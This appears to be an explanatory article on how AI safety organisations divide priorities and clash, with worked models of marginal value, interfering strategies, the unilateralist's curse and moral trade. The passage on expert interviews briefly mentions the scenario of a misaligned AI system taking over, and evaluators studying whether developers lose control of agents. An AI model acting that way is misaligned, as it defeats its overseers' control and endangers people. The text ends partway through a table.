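# Cooperation and conflict among AI safety organisations over priorities

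## The organisations, their strategies and where they collide

AI safety is the effort to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The people who work on it include researchers, lobbyists, protesters and philanthropists at charities, universities, government offices and some of the companies that build the most powerful systems. Most of them would agree on a one-sentence description of the goal, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what to do first: technical research, better safety policies inside companies, regulation, a pause in development, an outright ban, or action on the harms that AI already causes.

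A "safety-minded actor" is any person or organisation whose stated aims include preventing serious harm from AI, whatever their strategy. The term therefore includes groups that would object to being classed together.

The organisations' disputes reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's guide from that month, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, sorts the participants by their beliefs, but sorting them by the work they do makes disputes between organisations easier to follow.

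### Who does what

Research groups work on the AI systems themselves. LawZero, a nonprofit led by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, believes that companies train their most advanced systems in ways that produce behaviour they cannot reliably control. It proposes a different design, Scientist AI, which would make predictions that people can inspect and would have no hidden goals of its own. If the design works, the system would never acquire the goals that would make it dangerous, so nobody would have to detect dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that this research had made him considerably more optimistic over the past year.

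Evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) test AI systems that others build. METR measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It hopes to give the world evidence-based warnings early enough to act on. It also prototyped the idea behind responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own policies tying the development of stronger models to stated safety measures. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses free access to their models.

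Policy institutes assume that many bad decisions happen because decision-makers lack information and expertise, so they supply both. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 74 people went through the institute's three-month fellowship that year, and alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies drafting safety policies and governments drafting laws also ask GovAI for advice.

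Advocacy groups want particular laws, and they will bargain to get them. Encode's *Our values and priorities* describes how, after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, the group sponsored SB 53, a state law that requires transparency about the risks of the most capable AI systems. Industry lobbyists got a requirement for third-party audits removed. Encode accepted the loss, then pushed for the same requirement in Illinois. Its theory is that modest laws accumulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which a former congressman and a technology entrepreneur founded in 2023, tries to help US policymakers build a framework that covers current harms, national security and emerging risks. It worked mainly in Washington until September 2026, when it announced a branch for state lawmakers, as Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reported.

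Campaigners for a pause or a ban think all of this falls short. A pause would temporarily halt the training of more powerful systems, and a ban would usually apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to this position from technical research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo, wrote that the field was very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time, and that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research from then on. MIRI now promotes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China. Under the draft in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as many, so the treaty would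 forbid training systems well below the current frontier.

Two other campaign groups want something similar but go about it differently. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups, organises protests and letters to politicians because, according to its *Theory of Change*, an international pause requires public awareness and support before politicians will feel responsible for one. Instead of protests, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes writing policies that would prohibit superintelligence, then briefing every relevant lawmaker and official and asking each of them to take a stance.

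AI ethics groups focus on existing harms, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded one of these groups, DAIR, after Google pushed her out as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) states its premise that these harms are preventable, provided that researchers free of large technology companies can set their own agenda alongside the communities affected. Another group, the AI Now Institute, concentrates on the power of the industry.

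Most of these groups rely on funders, who try to reduce harm indirectly by choosing the people whose work will do the most good. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. An older Open Philanthropy grant page lists four grants worth $9.42 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory working on ways to make AI systems behave as intended, with the aim of reducing global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving also supports LawZero and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute funds other groups, including LawZero, and runs its own campaigns. It organised the 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

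Some participants see this as a sensible division of labour. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs citizens, organisers, reformers and rebels at the same time. They count experts and science communicators among the citizens, PauseAI among the organisers, and MIRI and ControlAI among the reformers. They concede that the scheme is a rule of thumb from practice. It also offers little help when one group thinks another's work is making things worse.

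### Facts, values and strategy

Some of these disagreements are about facts: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether governments could coordinate to prevent it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, a figure that Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports with open exasperation. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* treats warnings like his as sincere, but wrong and counterproductive to AI safety. MIRI answers the objection that states lack the political will for a treaty by pointing out that political will for a policy is often absent until it suddenly appears. That shows a treaty is possible, but nobody can say with much confidence how probable it is.

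Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about what form it would take and whether to advocate a pause. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the classic scenario in which a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from its operators') takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Three thought advocating a pause was a mistake, and one favoured a pause. The sample is small, it includes nobody from MIRI, and the views are now old. Still, everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which should have made agreement more likely.

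Other disagreements are about values, specifically whose harms count and how much. A quick way to identify them is to imagine the factual dispute settled. Suppose everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was exactly 1 per cent. Someone who gives full weight to all the generations who might otherwise have lived would probably still put that risk ahead of nearly everything else. Someone who thinks people suffering injustice today have the strongest claims might not, and no further evidence about AI would change either person's mind. Two of McLean's interviewees criticised AI safety people for dismissing racism, sexism and concentrated power on the grounds that extinction mattered infinitely more.

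In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, although outsiders often assume that AI ethics groups care less about the future. Loi and colleagues object to a debate driven by extreme positions and think it produces weak governance.

Groups that agree on the facts and share the same values can still disagree about strategy. The clearest example is ControlAI and PauseAI, which hardly differ on the danger. ControlAI believes that most politicians have never properly heard about it. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that other policy organisations worry too much about respectability because they wrongly think persuasion is the hard part. Da Rui and Fournes argue almost the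 opposite. They imagine a ControlAI expert giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament, who believes all of it but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about AI. They say a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them in Brussels that she agreed with them and asked for more public support.

Both sides have some evidence. ControlAI reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefed, more than 110 in all, went on to support its campaign, so information alone clearly has some effect. But backing a campaign carries far less political risk than fighting an industry over a bill, and PauseAI worries about the risk of that fight.

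A broader strategic split is between inside work, which seeks safety from within companies or government or through private negotiation with them, and outside pressure through public campaigns, protest, lawsuits and elections. Daniel Filan, one of McLean's interviewees, said that AI safety had mostly relied on inside work, while environmentalists had mostly used outside pressure. McLean wrote that it "seems difficult to tell" which works better.

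### Four forms of conflict

When disagreements between these organisations turn into conflict, it takes four main forms, some much more damaging than others.

The mildest form of conflict is competition for money, staff and attention. It requires no ill will, since a donor may choose one group over another. By its own count, PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 over three years, and in 2026 it expected to run out of money that October. LawZero had a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Staff are scarce too. One commenter on MIRI's announcement of its turn to policy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

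Groups also contradict one another in public, as in Alfour's essay and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed products look all-powerful, helps the industry attract investment and narrows the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. Public disagreement can correct mistakes, but it can also give hesitant politicians a reason to wait until the experts have finished arguing.

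Opposing another group's proposal goes further, because the aim is to stop it. Hubinger complained to McLean that Conjecture, the AI startup from which ControlAI grew, had argued against responsible scaling policies for not going far enough. Nora Belrose, another interviewee, opposed a stricter measure, arguing that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models and drive development to places with looser rules. If she is right, PauseAI's success would make her own kind of work harder.

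Finally, a group may try to reduce another group's influence. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how a protester from Stop AI, a group known for civil disobedience, jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference in 2025 and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Quieter versions are more common. ControlAI's explanation of its plan includes over 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy, and PauseAI US has publicly stressed that it does not work with Stop AI. It is hard to tell from outside whether a passage like ControlAI's is plain public criticism or an attempt to make readers trust the funder less.

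The distinction matters because defeating a proposal affects only that proposal, while a critic who persuades donors and officials that Open Philanthropy has poor judgement also weakens the standing of everyone it funds, including groups whose work the critic may like.

### Whether AI companies belong on the map

Whether AI companies count as safety organisations is one of the oldest arguments in the field. OpenAI (2026) states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in every area, benefits all of humanity. When Anthropic was new, its president said it was focused on having the culture and governance to "responsibly explore and develop safe AI systems as we scale". Both companies are safety-minded by their stated aims, but many people give those aims very little weight when so much money is involved.

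In a 2022 essay, the blog Astral Codex Ten made a somewhat uneasy case for including the AI companies. People worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, often because of that worry. The companies employ safety teams that do good work and give them access to the latest models. The theory is that a careful developer in the lead can take its time, whereas a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that respond to such pressure and let competitors who care less take the lead. The essay illustrates the choice with admittedly made-up dates, superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044.

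Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the existence of the three companies was probably a bad thing, since it may have brought dangerous systems closer and started the race that everyone says they fear. Filan told McLean that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Three interviewees complained that the safety community was too cosy with the companies. Researchers employed by a company have an interest in its success, and their contracts may restrict what they can say about it, in some cases for life. Coxon made much the same charge in 2026, and his experience of working at two of the companies gave it more weight.

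Much of this depends on comparing the world as it is with one in which these companies had never started, which nobody can do. The argument for careful leaders is also weaker if a careful leader makes everyone else move faster, and even the 2022 essay says OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. The companies' actions are easier to observe, and they are mixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other heads of AI companies called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned. But Texas Public Radio also names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a founder of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation.

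It seems reasonable to include the companies here on the basis of their stated goals, and to assess their trustworthiness separately, since it differs between companies and perhaps from year to year. Other groups have to deal with them whether or not they trust them. After OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the story went viral, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had to decide how hard to hit back at a company that, according to Qureshi (2026), she would need to negotiate with for years.

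## Choosing a priority when other groups are choosing too

An AI safety group's best priority depends on what other groups are doing as well as on what matters most. Other groups' choices change how much good one more project would do, sometimes enough to turn a useful project into a harmful one. If a group were alone in the field, asking what matters most would be roughly the right approach. The reasoning is easiest when groups want the same things and only have to divide the work, and it gets harder as they come to see one another's work as useless or dangerous.

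### Marginal value

The marginal value of an area is how much good the next unit of money or work would do there, given what others already do. It usually falls as more money and work go into the area, because people tend to take the best opportunities first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending x million dollars on area A (perhaps technical research) produces 10·ln(1+x) units of good, where ln is the natural logarithm. Spending the same amount on area B (perhaps advice to lawmakers) produces 6·ln(1+x). A matters more in the sense that it does two-thirds more good than B at any equal level of spending. But suppose A already has 9 million dollars and B has nothing. The rate at which extra money does good is the slope of each curve, 10/(1+x) for A and 6/(1+x) for B, so it is 1 unit per million dollars in A and 6 in B.

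So a group that thinks A matters more should still fund B until B has 5 million dollars. At that point both rates equal 1, and the group should start dividing new money between the two. This conclusion can hold even when groups disagree a lot about importance. Someone would have to think A ten times as important as B, at equal spending, to be indifferent about where the first dollar went.

The assumption of logarithmic returns has some support. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that in areas with many dissimilar problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce about the same amount of progress. He is mainly describing research, but thinks the rule might also apply to lobbying for a range of related policies. As one example, he notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year followed a roughly straight line while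 spending grew exponentially, though he admits this may have other causes. He expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower.

The best choice of priority depends heavily on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to grants as "logarithmic by default", meaning that doubling the spending in an area halves the value of the next dollar. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, Open Philanthropy assumed that returns fall more slowly, with a doubling of spending cutting the value of the next dollar by only about 23 per cent. A campaign for a single law may not follow either pattern, because half the votes needed to pass a bill produce no law. The last million dollars spent on it could therefore be worth far more than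 the first.

Somebody also has to estimate the numbers used in such a comparison. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how people would trade one kind of AI safety grant against another. One commenter valued the survey's governance researcher at less than half the median answer, and valued a person with long experience of government at more than ten times as much as that researcher. Another could not understand why a think tank at the United Nations had scored so low. Differences of that size are enough to reverse the result of the example above.

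Some funders make the guesswork explicit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes how each adviser draws a marginal value curve for every applicant, then revises it after talking to the other advisers. The funders draw their own curves for how far to defer to each adviser. This lets people see where their guesses differ, though the guesses may still be wrong.

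*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes a less mathematical version of the argument, holding that an extra unit of effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. It points out that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did, and cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance first. The meetings show that safety groups are outnumbered, which is some reason to think B is neglected, but they do not show that one more meeting would change an official's mind.

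If all the groups act on the same survey, they may put too much money into a neglected priority. In the invented example, ten groups with a million dollars each might all notice that B is empty and move there together. B would then have 10 million dollars and a rate of about 0.55, well below A's.

None of this helps when groups disagree about whether the work does good or harm. Someone who thinks that work in B makes a catastrophe more likely would see B's lack of money as a good thing.

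### Dividing the work

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and its largest funder as of 2023 was Coefficient Giving. It would call the ten groups' mistake "single-player" thinking, which means choosing the best action on the assumption that nobody else will react. Its *Doing good together* recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out how the community would ideally spread itself across them, and then ask what each of them could do to bring the actual spread closer to the ideal.

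It suggests, as a rough guess, that 40 per cent of people work in the most effective area, 23 per cent in the next one or two, 12 per cent on research into priorities, 15 per cent across neglected areas that might turn out to matter, and 10 per cent in areas where success is likely. It cautions that any of these figures could easily move by ten points. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a similar portfolio argument in a 2026 dispute over how AI safety groups should speak to the public.

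The approach also changes how a group should count its own achievements. Suppose a group does a job worth 10 units that another group would have done anyway with 80 per cent probability. On a simple calculation, the first group gets credit for 2 units. But it has also freed the other group to do another project. If that project is worth 6 units, the first group gets credit for a further 0.8 × 6, or 4.8, making 6.8 in total. The correction only helps among groups that like each other's work. If the first group thinks the other's next project would do 6 units of harm, then by its own estimate taking over the job leaves the world 2.8 units worse off.

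Comparative advantage is about who should do which job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* compares the good that two hypothetical people, Carlie and Dave, would each do in two roles, and the same arithmetic applies to organisations.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11 units. But if each role needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, which produces 8 units (7 + 1) rather than 6 (2 + 4). This holds even though Dave is better at outreach than at research, and Carlie is better at research than he is, because he gives up only 3 units by leaving outreach, while she would give up 5.

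The example depends on Dave being willing to move. If he insists on outreach, Carlie's best choice is research, where she adds 2. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks comparative advantage matters most when jobs are limited or depend on one another, when the community's skills do not match its needs, and when people respond to each other's choices. It also says that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore what others do, which is true of much of AI safety.

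*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* is even more sceptical, arguing that the circumstances the theory requires are rare and that it misleads people more often than it helps them. The theory is certainly hard to apply to whole organisations. Judging MIRI's move from technical research to policy and communications this way would require knowing how much good research MIRI gave up, how well it campaigns, and who else would have done either kind of work.

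AI safety organisations can divide the work without a central office by watching one another and talking, provided that each wants the others to succeed. 80,000 Hours encourages people to think of the community as something like a single entity, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Doing good together*, accepts that people should coordinate and treats whether groups are agents in their own right as a separate question. She thinks a theory with only individual agents is missing nothing fundamental.

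### When strategies interfere

Often they do not want that, or want it less than they want their own strategy to succeed. Two groups' strategies interfere when one group's success makes the other's less likely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one strategy has a 0.30 chance of preventing a catastrophe, another has a 0.10 chance, and the two are independent, meaning that knowing whether one worked wouldn't change the chance that the other did. The chance that both fail is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63, so the chance that at least one works is 0.37.

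The group behind the second strategy plans a campaign that would raise its own chance to 0.15. For instance, it might want a ban and attack company safety policies as a sham, which would win recruits but make the policies harder to defend. If the attack did not harm the first strategy, the chance that at least one strategy works would rise from 0.37 to about 0.41. If the attack lowers the first strategy's chance to p, the total becomes 1 − 0.85 × (1 − p), which is higher than 0.37 only if p stays above about 0.26.

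So if the campaign raises the second strategy's chance of success by five points, it can lower the first strategy's chance by only about four before the overall chance of success falls. The break-even loss is smaller than the gain because the first strategy is more likely to succeed. An extra success for the second is redundant 30 per cent of the time, when the first would have worked anyway, but the second makes up for a lost success of the first only 15 per cent of the time. A group that tracks only its own prospects would see them improve by half and might never notice that it had made everyone less safe.

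The assumption that the two strategies succeed or fail independently is probably false. If AI turns out to be easy to control, careful companies and a modest law might both be enough, and if it is extremely hard, both might fail. At one extreme, the second strategy works only in situations where the first would have worked too. The chance that at least one works is then 0.30, the campaign adds nothing to it, and any damage to the first strategy lowers it. At the other extreme, the two never work in the same situation. The chance that at least one works is then 0.40, and the campaign is worthwhile as long as it lowers the first strategy's chance by less than five percentage points. MIRI's argument for a treaty is closer to this second extreme, since MIRI wants the treaty because it expects technical research to fail.

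The calculation is very different if the first strategy does net harm. If company policies reassure governments without making anyone safer, weakening them is a benefit in itself, and the campaign is worth running even if it does nothing for the ban. Nora Belrose's objection to a pause has the same form, except that the pause is the strategy said to do harm, by driving development to places with looser rules.

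Few people can be certain whether a priority will help or harm, but they can estimate the probability of each. A critic who thinks company policies are 60 per cent likely to help and 40 per cent likely to do equal harm should value their success at about a fifth of what a confident supporter would, since 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.2. She would therefore accept damage to them that the supporter thinks reckless, even though both have calculated correctly.

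The people planning a campaign usually also estimate its effects, and they have an incentive to be optimistic about the gain and vague about the damage. Nobody can forecast AI policy precisely enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.26. The calculation is more useful for making critics say whether they believe the other group's work is useful but worth sacrificing, or harmful. A campaigner can easily shift from one claim to the other in a speech, though the two need very different evidence.

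*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers a reason to doubt whether a movement should divide itself among strategies at all. It models a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing humans and people who want to deploy it unchecked. The two sides fight a series of battles. If the first movement has m parts and its opponent has n, the movement loses the war once it has lost m more battles than it has won, and wins once it has won n more than it has lost. Splitting into more parts lets a movement survive more defeats, but it makes each part weaker and so more likely to lose its battle.

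With an opponent in ten parts, their basic formula gives the movement these chances of winning:

| Parts in the movement | Opponent equally strong | Opponent four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% |
| 4 | 97% | 1% |

Some division helps a little against an equal opponent but is disastrous against a much stronger one. Park and Tegmark prove more generally that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough.

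In the model, groups may still refuse to unite, because each member gives up c at the start to join a larger coalition. If the movement wins, the member gains b in every later period, which is worth b/(e<sup>r</sup> − 1) in total to a member that discounts the future at rate r. A member agrees to unite only if this total, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is greater than c. Members who are shortsighted or think the cause is hopeless therefore stay out. The model also allows b to be negative for a member whom the movement's victory would harm, and such a member has no reason to help it unite.

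The model rests on the assumption that groups' strengths add up when they merge, and it leaves out the possibility that a united movement might choose the wrong plan. It is therefore more relevant when safety groups face industry lobbyists over a particular bill than when they are choosing between theories of how to make AI safe. Because it is so uncertain which theory is right, having several gives some protection against error.

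### The unilateralist's curse

A single group can take some actions without the agreement of others. Anyone who discovers a dangerous technique can publish it, and one reckless stunt can embarrass a whole movement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that such actions happen too often even when everyone is trying to serve the common good. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

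In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With five groups and a 20 per cent chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 per cent. With ten groups it is 89 per cent. This can happen even if no group is biased or foolish, because the most optimistic group's approval is enough for the action to go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

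The same formula works when any one group can block something good. Suppose legislators will pass a safety bill only if no prominent safety group objects. If each of five groups has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good bill harmful, a good bill fails 67 per cent of the time. The curse therefore applies as much to a group about to denounce an ally's bill as to one about to publish something dangerous.

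Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this takes time and they may still disagree.

A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if every other group has decided against acting, so it should judge the action on the assumption that all the others have considered and rejected it. In one version of the model, both the true values and the errors in groups' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With two groups, each should then act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational agents can allow for the unilateralist's curse, although people often treat it as a flaw in collective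 action that affects all agents.

The last remedy is for a group to defer in action while keeping its own opinion. It might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote with the other groups, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. Voting can help a great deal. In the example with five groups, the chance that at least three wrongly approve the harmful act is only about 6 per cent. 80,000 Hours similarly advises following the median view when an action is risky, and reports having seen the problem among effective altruists.

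Deference does harm, however, when the majority is wrong. Suppose an action would do good, but a common prejudice gives each of the five groups only a 40 per cent chance of recognising this. If each group acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one takes the action is 92 per cent. If they wait for a majority to favour it, the chance is 32 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* repeats the objection and says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. This slightly overstates what they wrote, which was that the benefit of universal conformity is "not at all clear" from the historical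 record. In their paper, they answer that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies suppressed dissent so heavily that some extra unilateral action may have been a useful correction. They think modern science rewards independence enough that the curse matters more now.

That reply has some force for AI safety, where people can found an organisation to pursue nearly any view. But a critic inside an AI company may face strong pressure to keep quiet, and telling that person to defer to colleagues would make an existing bias worse.

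Groups that settle a decision by vote must also decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to take the action, but note that this would exclude people who could have acquired the means to act and chose not to out of caution. They also consider including everyone the action would affect, and excluding anyone who will not accept the result. In AI, the choice of voters could decide the outcome, since companies able to train the most powerful models would probably vote differently from safety researchers or the public.

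Counting organisations may also overstate how many independent opinions there are. Five groups that share a funder, read the same reports and hire each other's staff may all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not much better evidence than one group's opinion.

### Moral trade

A group that thinks some work makes catastrophe more likely will not support that work because of any estimate of its marginal value. But the group may still be able to make a deal with the people doing the work.

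In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes trades that become possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the donations would cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they each give it their $1,000 instead, and both think the world is better for it.

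Suppose one AI safety group plans to spend $1 million supporting a bill and another plans to spend $1 million opposing it, with no net effect. If both also want AI companies to protect their models from theft, they could each spend the money on that instead. They would not have to agree about the bill or like each other.

The trade can work even if both groups overrate themselves. Suppose, following Ord's arithmetic, that each believes its campaign is twice as effective as its opponent's. Each then thinks that running both campaigns would do as much for its side as spending $500,000 unopposed. The alternative is $2 million for security, so each should accept if a dollar spent on security does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar spent on its campaign. The trade can also work if the budgets differ. A group with $10 million facing a group with $1 million could cancel $1 million of its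 campaign spending and spend the other $9 million as planned.

Ord also considers two people who would achieve more by working together but each prefer their own project. They could toss a coin, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a cause chosen by the person who joins. A deal like this can work in the same way between groups that share values and disagree only about facts, though it is not strictly moral trade. Those groups could also try to find out who is right.

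Groups can compromise without an explicit bargain. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person choosing between two options. The first is worth 10 to that person and 30 to everyone else, and the second is worth 11 to that person and 10 to everyone else. It recommends the first. The others' strong preference for it is some evidence that it is better than it looks to the person choosing, and the goodwill may bring favours later. Whether a group owes an ally this kind of compromise when it expects nothing in return is a moral question as well as a strategic one.

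Trust is the main practical obstacle. Each side needs to know that the other has kept its promise, which it can check from accounts or public statements. Each also needs to know that the other would have acted differently without the deal. Ord thinks this is much harder, since people are often unsure what they themselves would have done. He expects trades to work best over a year or less, between people who know each other's character. Otherwise, a group might announce a campaign it never meant to run, hoping someone would pay it to stop. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if the offers clearly did more harm than good.

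*Counterfactual Trust* points out that money given to a compromise charity may free other donors to spend more on things the giver opposes. For example, if the two AI groups jointly fill a security project's budget, a third donor might move its money to the campaign that one of the groups has just agreed to cancel.

There have been few real attempts to arrange such trades. Before the 2012 US presidential election, the website Repledge planned to pair donations to the Democrats with equal donations to the Republicans and send both to charity instead. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before any trade took place. Ord knew of no legal obstacle to a similar service for causes other than elections.

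A trade that satisfies both sides can still harm people outside it. Ord thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits as long as people of all views take part. That is less reassuring in AI safety, where two well-funded groups could agree to stop fighting over a bill that matters a great deal to a third group with nothing to trade.

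## Moral arguments for and against opposing an ally

Two safety groups that have failed to agree, divide the work or strike a bargain still have to decide how to treat each other. One may think, perhaps correctly, that attacking the other would make AI safer. Many people feel that groups still owe some restraint to others who share their aim, while others think this feeling is why well-meaning groups lose. Much of the writing on both sides comes from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These writers mostly argue from consequences, so their moral disagreement is largely about which consequences people overlook.

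### Conflict without enmity

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at MIRI, worries about activists who raise awareness of AI risk by telling stories about enemies. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), he argues that promoting enmity can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. Groups that believe they must destroy each other to get what they want are more likely to try it than groups that expect to find an arrangement that suits both.

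Critch doesn't object to conflict itself, since two parties in conflict may both be working hard on a solution, whereas enemies generally don't look for one. He also thinks a true statement about enmity can do harm, because repeating it makes the enmity more likely to start or last. Suppose someone privately asks Alice whether the leaders of two groups hate each other. She does no harm by leaving the question to them, and very little by once telling an unconnected colleague that they do. She does more harm by telling people who work with the groups, and more still by announcing it at a meeting of both. A prominent post warning one leader that the other wants to destroy him does the most harm.

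Critch's public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch noticed that almost nobody asked whether it was wise to encourage enmity between military leaders and AI developers.

He believes that behaviour like this raises the risk of extinction, but he says he is arguing only for the weaker claim that it could lead to harm. He admits that the benefits of open discussion might outweigh that harm. The argument is even weaker for two charities, because they have no weapons to use on each other. They would mainly lose cooperation, since neither would propose a moral trade to a group it believed was acting in bad faith.

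Two replies to Critch are hard to dismiss. One commenter pointed out that enmity can be one-sided. If one group already treats another as an enemy, the second may be worse off for not noticing, and telling it may be a favour. Another argued that holding back for fear of causing enmity distorts the truth. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to be on worse terms than ordinary business rivals. Many plans for governing AI assume that such people can work together, and those plans will be bad if everyone who knows of such conflicts keeps quiet. Critch's scale accounts for how loudly Alice speaks and to whom, but not for how much her listeners need to know.

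A third commenter said that people trying to cause serious harm need to be stopped, and that no compromise with them is possible. Someone replied that a critic can condemn what people do without telling them what kind of people they are. Someone who is repeatedly called a murderer may decide he has little left to lose by doing other bad things, and bystanders who might have persuaded him to change course may conclude that talking is useless. This psychology is speculative, but the distinction between conduct and character is useful because it lets a critic judge a group's conduct as severely as the facts require.

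### Helping a rival when it is cheap

Brian Tomasik's defence of restraint is more calculating. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he advises helping groups with different values when it requires little sacrifice, and not doing them great harm for a small gain, unless they are working against you.

He imagines a university fair with booths for two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. Each club thinks the other's editor is bad for the world, and counts every signup for its rival as minus half a signup of its own. A club can spend its time helping to organise the fair, which brings 10 signups to each club, or improving its own booth, which brings 15 to itself and none to its rival. Helping is therefore worth 10 − 5, or 5, and working on the booth is worth 15. Adding up both clubs' choices gives these values, with Emacs first:

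| | Vi helps with the fair | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps with the fair | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

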